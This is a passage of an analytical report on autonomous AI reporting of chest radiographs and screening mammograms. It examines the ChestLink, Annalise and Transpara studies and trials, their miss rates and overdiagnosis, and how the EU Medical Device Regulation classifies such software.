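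ChestLink's only critical miss was a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The radiologist who wrote the original report had also called the image normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the infection, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*. Plesner told RSNA that the team could not find any radiograph on which the system had made a major mistake. But ChestLink cleared only 130 radiographs, so with one critical miss, the true rate could be as high as about 36 per 1,000 (4.7 ÷ 130).

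### Choosing a threshold

The Danish group next studied how far the threshold could be relaxed. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a system from Annalise.ai (now Harrison.ai) on the radiographs of 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. The company had not designed the system to clear normal radiographs. For this study, the company converted the system's scores for 85 remarkable findings to a common scale and used the highest as the score for the whole radiograph.

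This time, the reference standard counted unremarkable findings as normal. Two chest radiologists rated 1,231 radiographs remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The table shows three possible thresholds. The numbers of remarkable radiographs cleared are calculated from the sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Unremarkable radiographs cleared | Remarkable radiographs cleared | Share of all radiographs cleared |
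|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% |

The last reduction in sensitivity is a poor trade-off. Lowering it from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable radiographs and about 11 more remarkable ones. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only another 41 unremarkable radiographs, but about 12 more remarkable ones.

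The researchers also asked whether the AI's mistakes were worse than radiologists'. The original reports had missed 158 remarkable radiographs, so the researchers set the AI's threshold to miss 158 as well. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the report.

| Grade | What the radiologist would have done about the finding | Missed by AI | Missed by reports |
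|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Call the treating doctor, check that the doctor already knew, or explicitly advise follow-up imaging | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | Report it and expect some action | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | Report it but expect no action | 80 | 100 |

Only the difference in critical misses was statistically significant. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account, which the AI does not do. An AI system that reports alone must therefore be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, the AI made no more critical misses than there were in the radiology reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

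Plesner concluded that AI could report more than 20% of all chest radiographs while making fewer clinically relevant errors than radiologists currently make. The figures support only a weaker claim, because the study compared the AI's misses with those in the reports on all 1,231 remarkable radiographs, but AI would replace the reports only on the radiographs it cleared. As with mammograms, clearing scans can reduce total misses only if radiologists read the remaining ones more accurately, which the study did not test.

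Automatic reporting would have added at least one missed tumour. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a patch of thickening on the lung's lining, and the radiologist had referred her for a CT scan. The AI would have reported her radiograph as normal when set to 98.0% sensitivity, but not at 99.0%.

### Using written reports as the reference standard

The Danish studies are small because specialists had to read every image again. Two much larger British studies used existing reports instead. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a conference presentation that compared ChestLink with 82,761 inpatient and outpatient reports. The researchers used text-analysis software to sort the reports into normal and abnormal.

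Of the 37,048 radiographs with normal reports, ChestLink called 9,821 (26.5%) normal, or about 12% of all the radiographs. It also called 426 radiographs normal when their reports described an abnormality. The researchers considered 15 of these cases clinically significant, or about 1.5 per 1,000 radiographs that ChestLink called normal.

In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a year-long silent trial of Annalise's system at five British hospital sites. The AI analysed new radiographs as they arrived but did not affect patients' care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 radiographs (20%) as normal. Experts reviewed cases in which the AI and the report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses, which is 0.25% of the radiographs the AI classified as normal. The researchers' reported miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all radiographs, including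 the 50,661 that the AI flagged.

Language tools also make mistakes. Storey and colleagues had to exclude 412 cases in which the tool had misread the report. The AI's negative predictive value of 94% implies that about 750 of the radiographs it called normal had reports labelled abnormal. If the 412 were all among these, more than half of the AI's apparent misses were errors by the language tool.

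Expert review can correct those errors, but it cannot find abnormalities that both the AI and the original report missed. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour and the AI cleared the radiograph, the study counts the result as correct and nobody reviews it. The same happens if the tool misreads an abnormal report as normal. In the 2023 Danish study, the original reports had missed 6.5% of critical radiographs, including the pneumonia that ChestLink also missed. The British method would have counted that case as correct, so its miss rates are probably too low.

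Schalekamp and colleagues made a similar criticism of a Finnish study of ChestLink, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (2022). The study reported a sensitivity of 99.8% for significant abnormalities, but experts had reviewed only the cases where ChestLink and the radiology report disagreed.

### Why results vary with the setting

Few patients on hospital wards have normal chest radiographs, but most radiographs from checks on healthy workers or visa applicants are normal. The table shows four studies from the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, with rates calculated from its counts. The studies used different AI systems and different definitions of abnormal.

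| Setting | Abnormal radiographs | Share of all radiographs cleared | Share of abnormal radiographs missed | Misses per 1,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 0.3% | 99.8% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1.5% | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.8 |
| Health screening, South Korea | 11.0% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 7.1 |
| Four hospitals, Denmark (ChestLink) | 71.9% | 8.5% | 0.9% | 76.9 |

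The last column mostly reflects how common abnormalities were, not how well each system detected them. ChestLink missed the smallest share of abnormal radiographs but has the highest figure, partly because the strict definition counted harmless findings as abnormal.

The review says that 42.3% of radiographs were cleared on average, but this average mixes two measures. For some studies it uses the share of all radiographs that were cleared, while for ChestLink in Denmark it uses 28%, the share of normal radiographs that were cleared.

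Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* reports that ChestLink cleared a similar share of normal radiographs at all four Danish hospitals, although some had more outpatients than others. The workload it saves therefore depends mainly on the share of radiographs that are normal. A system that clears 28% of normal radiographs will clear about 8% of all radiographs in a hospital where 28% are normal, and about 22% in a clinic where 80% are normal.

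Oxipit says that up to 80% of radiographs in primary care may be normal, but the proportion was lower in the Finnish study, which used radiographs from primary care centres in Oulu. Specialists reviewed 9,579 radiographs and classed 4,644 (48%) as normal (Oxipit, 2022). Many of the centres' patients had chronic illnesses.

### Prospective evidence

The review, published in January 2026, found eleven studies of AI that sorts chest radiographs for a wide range of abnormalities, only two of which were prospective. It rated the certainty of the overall evidence as low, yet concluded that the technology is ready for clinical use.

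The larger prospective study, in Moscow, covered 575,549 preventive examinations. AI cleared 54.8% of them, and costs fell by 43.7% over five months. The review lists the AI's sensitivity as 99.9%, with no false alarms. The lack of false alarms is implausible, because it would mean that 45% of people who came for a routine check had an abnormality, whereas the same review puts the usual rate at 1–20%. The calculation seems to count every radiograph that the AI flagged as truly abnormal. The miss rate among cleared radiographs is more informative, at 290 of 315,491, or 0.9 per 1,000. The review's first author also led the Moscow study.

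The other prospective study covered 20,944 radiographs at a hospital in Singapore. The AI cleared 28.6% of them, but about 5% of those were abnormal. This suggests the much lower share of abnormal radiographs among those cleared in Moscow partly reflects a healthier population.

*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* tested another system on 1,910 people, 29% of whom had abnormal radiographs. At its more sensitive threshold, the system detected 97% of the abnormal radiographs and correctly classified 79% of the normal ones. That is a far larger share of the normal ones than ChestLink cleared in Denmark, but the system also missed a larger share of the abnormal ones.

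The silent trial by Storey and colleagues adds prospective evidence from 2026, but radiologists still reported every radiograph. It therefore shows what the AI would have missed but not how patients fare when no radiologist reads the image. No randomised trial appears to have compared autonomous reporting of chest radiographs with ordinary reporting.

### ChestLink in use

Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. A hospital first runs it on old radiographs to estimate how many it could report as normal. ChestLink then writes preliminary reports that staff check, and finally it reports normal radiographs on its own. Most of what is known about its use comes from Oxipit's accounts of three sites, in *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022), *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance* and *Transforming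 radiology workflows*.

| Site | Use | Company's figures | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaunas city clinic, Lithuania | Health checks for workers, drivers and travellers | Could report 26% of all the clinic's chest radiographs, and 40% of those from healthy patients | Patients with a normal result leave without waiting for a report |
| Šeškinė clinic, Lithuania | Occupational health checks | Reports about 80% of these radiographs | The examining doctor acts on the AI's result at once, but payment rules require a radiologist to sign every report |
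| Leiden University Medical Centre, the Netherlands | Sorting hospital radiographs | Could report 15–20% of radiographs | A doctor validates every result |

The Kaunas clinic is the clearest example of ChestLink working without review, but the evidence is a press release. The clinic takes 110,000 chest radiographs a year, and 26% of these would be 28,600, but the real number was probably much smaller because ChestLink was installed only in the clinic's occupational medicine centre. Radiologists there may also have to sign the reports afterwards, if the payment rules at the Šeškinė clinic also apply in Kaunas.

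The 80% at Šeškinė is surprisingly high for a system that could clear only 40% of healthy patients' radiographs in Kaunas. Oxipit does not explain the difference, but people who come for occupational checks may have fewer old findings than a clinic's other healthy patients, or Šeškinė may use a less strict threshold.

The hospital in Leiden tested ChestLink on about 20,000 radiographs but has not let the software report alone, because it believes the law requires a doctor to validate each result. The hospital takes 80 to 100 chest radiographs a day, and each takes three to four minutes to read. Clearing 15–20% of them automatically would save 36 to 80 minutes a day, but probably less in practice, because normal radiographs are quicker to read than abnormal ones, as Schalekamp and colleagues note. The hospital is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let ChestLink clear many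 more.

Oxipit says hospitals can follow ChestLink's reports on a dashboard and receive regular summaries. Its accounts of the three sites do not include the number of abnormalities ChestLink missed in routine use, and no independent audit of ChestLink's unreviewed reports appears to have been published. Šeškinė also uses a second Oxipit product that compares radiologists' reports with the AI's findings and sends an alert every month or two. This product checks the radiologists' work, so it cannot reveal abnormalities the AI missed.

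The Swedish medical software company Sectra agreed to buy Oxipit in March 2026 (Sectra, 2026) and completed the purchase on April 15, according to BriefGlance's *Sectra Acquires Oxipit to Boost Autonomous AI in Radiology*. Sectra already offered ChestLink through its online marketplace. It plans to keep selling Oxipit's products in Europe, seek approval in other markets and run Oxipit's team as a centre for AI development. Sectra did not say in its announcement how many radiographs ChestLink reports or how many hospitals use it without review. It expected the purchase to have no material effect on its sales or operating profit that year.

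SIIM's *AI in Practice*, the announcement of a 2026 webinar on Sectra's products, describes the technology as reducing the volume of work "without adding risk". The British comparison with 82,761 reports found a small risk of about 1.5 clinically significant misses per 1,000 cleared radiographs, which is probably an undercount because of its method.

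## Trials of screening mammography with fewer or no human readers

Mammography has better evidence than chest radiography because several trials have used AI on women as they came for screening. Unlike in comparisons on stored mammograms, women in these trials who are recalled only because of AI can have further tests. In most of the trials, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The exception is AITIC, the Spanish trial mentioned earlier, which tested a strategy of leaving almost two-thirds of examinations unread. For comparison, two radiologists also read each of those examinations, so no woman's result depended on AI alone.

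### How AITIC worked

The trial took place at the breast screening unit in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. It included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for the programme's routine two-yearly screening. Of these, 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. The results appeared in Nature Medicine in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises them in detail.

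The unit assessed every examination in two ways. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. Under the AI strategy, ScreenPoint's Transpara first scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read those that scored 8 to 10 with the AI's help. Both strategies covered the same women, so differences between groups of women could not distort the comparison.

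| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings (two per examination) | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6%. The researchers set a relative noninferiority margin of 5% for both cancer detection and recall. Detection was noninferior, and significantly higher with AI. Recall rose by 14.8%, which exceeds the margin. AuntMinnie incorrectly reported that recall was also noninferior.

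The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, or roughly six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. If a reading takes one minute and assessing a recalled woman takes an hour, as in the Norwegian estimates described earlier, the strategy saved about 660 hours of reading, but its extra recalls added about 220 hours of assessment. A programme with a consensus discussion, which Córdoba lacks, might have had fewer extra recalls.

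Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2023) report in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* that the unit's radiologists had used AI support for double reading since March 2021. Radiologists without that experience might do worse. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, list AITIC author Alejandro Rodríguez-Ruiz as working at ScreenPoint, the manufacturer.

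### Where the extra cancers came from

The two strategies together found 252 cancers.

| | Found by both strategies | Found only by standard reading | Found only by the AI strategy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,917 examinations the AI cleared | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 11,384 examinations radiologists read with AI | 174 | 13 | 54 | 241 |
| All examinations | 174 | 24 | 54 | 252 |

Clearing a scan cannot find a cancer, so the whole gain in detection came from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with the AI's help. They found 228 cancers in these examinations, compared with 187 under standard reading. The 41 additional cancers more than offset the 11 in scans that the AI had cleared.

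A programme that cleared the same examinations but read the rest without AI would have found only those 187 cancers, if its radiologists read them as the standard readers did. That is 5.6% fewer than the 198 found by reading everything, a larger fall than the trial's 5% margin allows. AITIC therefore supports clearing low-scoring scans only in combination with AI-assisted double reading of the others. It did not test clearing in a programme with a single reader, as in the United States.

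The trial also cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI's marks on the images. Among the examinations that radiologists read under the AI strategy, about 21 per 1,000 contained a cancer that either strategy found, compared with 8 per 1,000 among all examinations. The experiments on prevalence described earlier suggest that readers become more suspicious when cancer is more common, which could explain some of the extra cancers detected and some of the extra recalls.

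### The eleven cleared cancers

The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, 63.6% of the total, and these included 11 cancers, 4.4% of those known. That is about 0.55 cancers per 1,000 cleared examinations, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 1.0. Most of the 11 cancers were subtle. One radiologist reading every cleared scan, at a minute each, would have needed at least 30 hours per cancer found.

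Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations. The reading workload fell by 62.1% for ordinary mammography and 65.5% for tomosynthesis, so the AI must have cleared about 10,800 mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations. That is about 0.2 missed cancers per 1,000 cleared mammograms and 1.0 per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations. The rate for ordinary mammograms is close to the 0.15 per 1,000 in the study of a million Norwegian examinations, which used a different AI system.

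The AI may be worse at reading tomosynthesis, but the difference could also come from how the trial counted misses. A cancer that the AI cleared counted as a miss only if the standard readers found it. Tomosynthesis shows radiologists some tumours that an ordinary mammogram hides, so some of the ordinary mammograms that the AI cleared may have contained cancers that nobody could see, and these would not have been counted.

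*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, an editorial by Yao and Chae (2026), describes a more favourable result from 30,724 stored Norwegian tomosynthesis examinations. Using AI to sort them could have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If standard reading with tomosynthesis in Córdoba had a detection rate close to the overall average, the nine cleared cancers there would be roughly a tenth of those it found.

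The benefits also differed between the two techniques. With ordinary mammography, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. These increases account for nearly all the extra cancers and recalls in the trial. With tomosynthesis, both rates stayed about the same. A unit that uses only tomosynthesis could therefore expect to save time but not to find more cancers.

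AITIC could not compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because women whose cancer was found by either strategy received treatment, so that cancer could not appear later as an interval cancer. Any interval cancer that did appear had been missed by both strategies and counts equally against each. The figure of 0.55 per 1,000 excludes interval cancers, so it is a minimum.

### Trials in which a radiologist read every mammogram

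At least one radiologist read each mammogram in three other large studies: MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and PRAIM (the German study of Vara's software by Eisemann and colleagues).

| Study | Role of the AI | Radiologists reading each mammogram | Cancer detection, without and with AI | Recall rate, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AITIC | Clears low scores and helps with the rest | None or two | 6.3 and 7.3 per 1,000 | 4.8% and 5.5% |
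| MASAI | Decides between one reader and two, and helps them | One or two | 5.0 and 6.4 per 1,000 | 2.0% and 2.2% (interim analysis) |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one of two readers | One | 4% higher with AI | 4% lower with AI |
| PRAIM | Tags normal scans and warns about suspicious ones | Two | 5.7 and 6.7 per 1,000 (adjusted) | 3.8% and 3.7% (adjusted) |

MASAI is the strongest of these studies because it assigned women at random to screening with or without AI. One radiologist read examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. Keeping one reader for every mammogram can cut readings by at most half, so larger reductions require leaving some scans unread by radiologists.

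Each woman in MASAI had only one kind of screening, so the researchers could compare interval cancers between the groups. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (82 women) and 1.76 without it (93 women), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met its noninferiority margin of 1.20. The result rules out an increase of much more than 18%, but does not establish a decrease. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless describes a 12% reduction as a finding of the trial.

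The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more dangerous kinds. For example, 38 were larger than 2 cm or more advanced, compared with 48 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present these numbers as descriptive, and they are too small to be strong evidence. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI supports using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader. It provides little evidence about leaving mammograms without a human reader. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing professionals with AI, because at least one radiologist still had to read each mammogram. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

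ScreenTrustCAD supports a different change, replacing one of the two readers with AI. AuntMinnie reported that the trial used Lunit's system and a paired design like AITIC's. Because of that design, it cannot compare interval cancers either. The gain in detection was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 9%. The trial also tested AI as a third reader, alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. According to Lehnen and colleagues, this combination found more cancers than ordinary double reading. However, it saves no reading time.

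### What PRAIM can and cannot show

PRAIM was the largest of the four, with 463,094 women screened, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara's software, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Radiologists could see the software's "normal" tags in the worklist before they chose. Some read the tagged examinations with Vara's software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because that program had better tools for studying suspicious images. The control group therefore received more of the difficult cases.

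Eisemann and colleagues changed their planned analysis to correct for this. They estimated each examination's probability of being in the AI group from its readers and its AI tag, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 5.7 | 6.7 |
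| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 38.4 | 44.5 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 38.3 | 37.4 |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in detection, to 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It may still be right, since the bias was real and the researchers chose the method by testing several on simulated data. They also ran a placebo analysis, in which AI should have had no effect, and found a 0.8% difference in detection. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the analysis could not exclude a moderate remaining bias.

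The software's warnings about examinations that a radiologist had rated harmless provide more direct evidence. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of the 2,233 cases in which they saw a warning, and 204 of those women had cancer. The other reader or the consensus conference might have caught some of these cancers without the warning, although Eisemann and colleagues believe they would all have been missed.

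PRAIM supports giving AI to two radiologists who both still read every mammogram. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged normal, the adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. Vara's case for autonomous reporting draws on this study, but the calculation was made after the fact and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations in the same way.

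It also counts only the cancers that radiologists found in the tagged examinations, and a "normal" tag may make readers less careful. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. Those in the control group, who did not use the software, found 25 among 107,164, or 0.23 per 1,000. Chance or the radiologists' choice of cases could also explain the difference. AITIC avoids this problem because its standard readers worked without AI.

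In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination it tagged normal and 67 seconds on each of the others. Examinations tagged normal made up 59% of the AI group but only about 46% of its reading time. AITIC's 63.6% reduction was in the number of readings, so reading time probably fell by less.

### Overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. Detecting such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment she did not need. The concern is greatest for carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of these tumours later become invasive, but doctors cannot reliably tell which ones will.

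In both AITIC and PRAIM, AI increased the detection of in situ cancers much more than of invasive ones. The AITIC numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | In situ cancers, without and with AI | Invasive cancers, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AITIC | 40 and 54 (+35%) | 158 and 174 (+10%) |
| PRAIM, per 1,000 women (adjusted) | 0.8 and 1.4 (+68%) | 4.8 and 5.2 (+8%) |

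Almost half of the extra cancers in AITIC were in situ, compared with a fifth of the cancers found by standard reading. In PRAIM, the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant, and detection of grade 1 invasive tumours, the least abnormal-looking, rose by 30% while detection of grade 3 tumours fell by 29%. This pattern is undesirable in a screening programme, but it was one of many comparisons and may be due to chance.

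*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes a more favourable view of MASAI. Most of the additional cancers in that trial were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel regards as a sign of real benefit. However, a tumour that grows too slowly ever to cause harm would look much the same as a dangerous one detected early.

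MASAI's counts leave the question open. Radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group, 76 more than the 262 in the control group. If AI had mainly found tumours that would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had far fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, although the groups were almost the same size. Because the groups were randomised, the AI group is unlikely to have started with 65 more tumours.

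Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed unnoticed for at least two years. Some would have appeared at the next screen or later, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have appeared. They also raise the trial's measured sensitivity, because each one counts as a cancer found but would not have counted as a miss during follow-up if screening had not found it. With 355 known cancers, like the control group, and the same 82 interval cancers, the AI group would have had a sensitivity of 76.9%. More than half of its 6.7-point advantage thus comes from cancers whose early detection may or may not have helped.

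Later screening rounds can help distinguish between the two possibilities. If AI finds dangerous cancers early, later screens should find more cancers in the control group, until its total catches up. If the gap persists for many years, at least some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. MASAI allows this comparison because it has a control group, and Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that studies of later rounds are needed. AITIC has no separate control group to follow, because it applied both strategies to every woman.

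Clearing a scan with AI reduces overdiagnosis when the missed tumour would have remained harmless, so clearing some of the 11 cancers in Córdoba may not have harmed the women concerned. In AITIC, the overdiagnosis risk comes from the AI-assisted reading of high-scoring examinations, which also produced the gain in detection.

### Trials under way

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, found that only one randomised trial, MASAI, had shown an increase in cancer detection. It called for another in a second health system. Britain has now started one, called EDITH, which is about six times as large as MASAI. It opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 (Zhang, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua News Agency, 2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in December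 that recruitment had begun.

EDITH plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. It randomises clinic days, not individual women, so everyone screened at a centre on the same day has the same kind of reading. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's public registration, describes three arrangements:

- Two people read each mammogram, as now.
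- One person reads each mammogram, and AI acts as the second reader.
- AI scores each mammogram first. One person reads it if the score is low and two if it is high, and they can see the AI's result.

One or more people arbitrate disagreements and, in the last arrangement, all mammograms with very high scores. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random from those approved for the trial, so the results will not depend on a single company's system. If the software cannot process a woman's images, two people read them. The analysis still counts her in the group assigned to her clinic day, so the trial measures how each arrangement works for all women.

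The researchers will regard detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, and will accept at most two extra recalls per 1,000. AITIC's strategy would have met the first condition but not the second, because it detected one extra cancer per 1,000 women and led to seven extra recalls. Recruitment is expected to continue until November 2028. The researchers will do the main analysis before interval cancers are known, and a final one after the women's second screening round or more than three years of follow-up.

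The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the EDITH trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. At least one person reads every mammogram in EDITH, so even a very good result would not show whether it is safe to leave some without a human reader. Randomised trials of AI in breast screening are also planned or in progress in Norway and the United States. A full test of autonomous clearing would have to assign women at random to a programme in which no person reads low-scoring mammograms, and then count the interval cancers.

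## European approval of AI that reports without a radiologist

A company needs a CE mark to sell an AI system in the EU that reports scans without a radiologist. The mark shows that the product meets EU requirements, but European law does not require a randomised trial of this use before the system is sold. ChestLink has a CE mark for reporting normal chest radiographs without a radiologist, and Vara has one for screening mammograms. Whether a hospital or screening programme may use them in this way depends on other laws, many of them national.

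### From intended purpose to CE mark

The main law is the Medical Device Regulation, which took effect on 26 May 2021. Under it, the manufacturer first defines the product's intended purpose, which includes any claims in its instructions and advertising. According to *Autonomous Radiology AI*, an analysis of the ChestLink approval by the consultancy Hardian Health, ChestLink is intended to look for findings that need action and, if it rules them out with confidence, to generate a report that no radiologist reads.

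The same software can have different intended purposes. Vara's system previously only prefilled a normal report for a radiologist, whereas the new certificate allows the AI's report to be issued without a radiologist's review. A company that marketed its software for this use without certifying it for that purpose would be breaking the law.

The intended purpose determines the risk class, which is I (lowest), IIa, IIb or III. Manufacturers of software above class I need a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. There are 51 such bodies for medical devices, according to a document from the Council of the European Union. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management and clinical evaluation, which is the evidence that the product is safe and does what the manufacturer claims. If satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer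 then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

After the sale, the manufacturer must collect data on how the product performs, update the clinical evaluation and undergo repeat audits. It does not have to publish the underlying data. Manufacturers of class III devices must at least publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but manufacturers of class IIb software need not, so hospitals and patients may be able to find out less about it.

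### Class IIb or class III

Under Rule 11 of the Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It belongs in class IIb if decisions based on that information could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed cancer can cause death, so on a literal reading both ChestLink and Vara seem to belong in class III.

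Under the less strict interpretation in official guidance, the class depends on the harm "reasonably likely" to follow if the software's information is wrong, not on how often such errors occur. A manufacturer therefore cannot argue for class IIb merely because its system rarely misses a cancer. It has to argue that a miss would usually have less serious consequences.

A May 2025 draft revision of the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) includes this table, which is based on an international framework. The group is made up of national representatives, and its guidance is not legally binding.

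| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Not serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

Software that reports scans as normal could be in class IIb because it makes a diagnosis in a serious but not critical situation. Hardian Health suspects that ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, made this argument. Hardian Health points out that a finding can hardly be critical if the radiograph could have waited three months in a backlog, and that emergency patients should have a CT scan anyway. The missed pneumonia in the Danish study fits this argument, since a CT scan found it five hours later. But the argument is weaker for a lung cancer that nobody suspects, because a normal report may end the investigation.

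One could also argue that clearing scans is triage, which the international framework treats as driving clinical management. That would put the software in class IIb even if the condition were critical. Vara calls its product "autonomous triage". But triage usually means deciding who should see a patient and how soon, whereas a woman whose mammogram Vara clears is not assessed again until her next screen.

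The examples in the guidance support a higher class. The European Commission's 2019 edition puts software that analyses images for melanoma, a skin cancer, in class III. The 2025 draft also puts software that diagnoses acute stroke from images in class III, and describes cancer as a critical disease in another example. A manufacturer could reply that women at screening have no symptoms and will be screened again in two or three years. Whether that justifies class IIb depends on how much harm a delayed diagnosis would do. Neither company appears to have published the reasoning it gave its notified body.

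Software can be in class IIb without being allowed to work alone. AuntMinnie reported that Qure.ai received a class IIb certificate for software that helps clinicians find abnormalities. Vara's earlier products were also in class IIb, according to The Next Web, so removing the radiologist did not put its software in a higher class. This is surprising because a product that goes from helping with a diagnosis to making one would normally move one column to the left in the table.

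The European Commission proposed a new version of Rule 11 in December 2025 to match the international framework more closely and avoid placing low-risk software in high classes, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, an industry position paper, objects that terms such as "inform" and "drive" remain too vague. This matters for reporting without a radiologist, because the software's class may depend on whether clearing a scan counts as driving patient management or as diagnosing. The proposal was still before the Council in June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026).

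### The two certificates

| | ChestLink | Vara |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2022 | 2 September 2026 |
| Reports without a radiologist | Chest radiographs with no findings that need action | Clearly normal mammograms, in organised screening only |
| Risk class | IIb | IIb |
| Notified body | TÜV Rheinland | Not disclosed |
| Main public evidence at the time | Company figures from pilot sites | A study in which radiologists still read every mammogram |

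ChestLink's approval caused some confusion at first because Oxipit published the certificate for its quality management system instead of the product's declaration of conformity. Hardian Health later saw the declaration and confirmed it was correct. The approval was almost certainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which had replaced the previous law ten months earlier. Hardian Health also cites the Regulation's Rule 11 to explain the product's class.

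The certificate describes ChestLink as a "standalone computer assisted diagnostic medical device for chest X-ray analysis and reporting", according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*. This wording does not mention normal radiographs or the absence of a radiologist, so a hospital has to read the full intended purpose to know what ChestLink may do.

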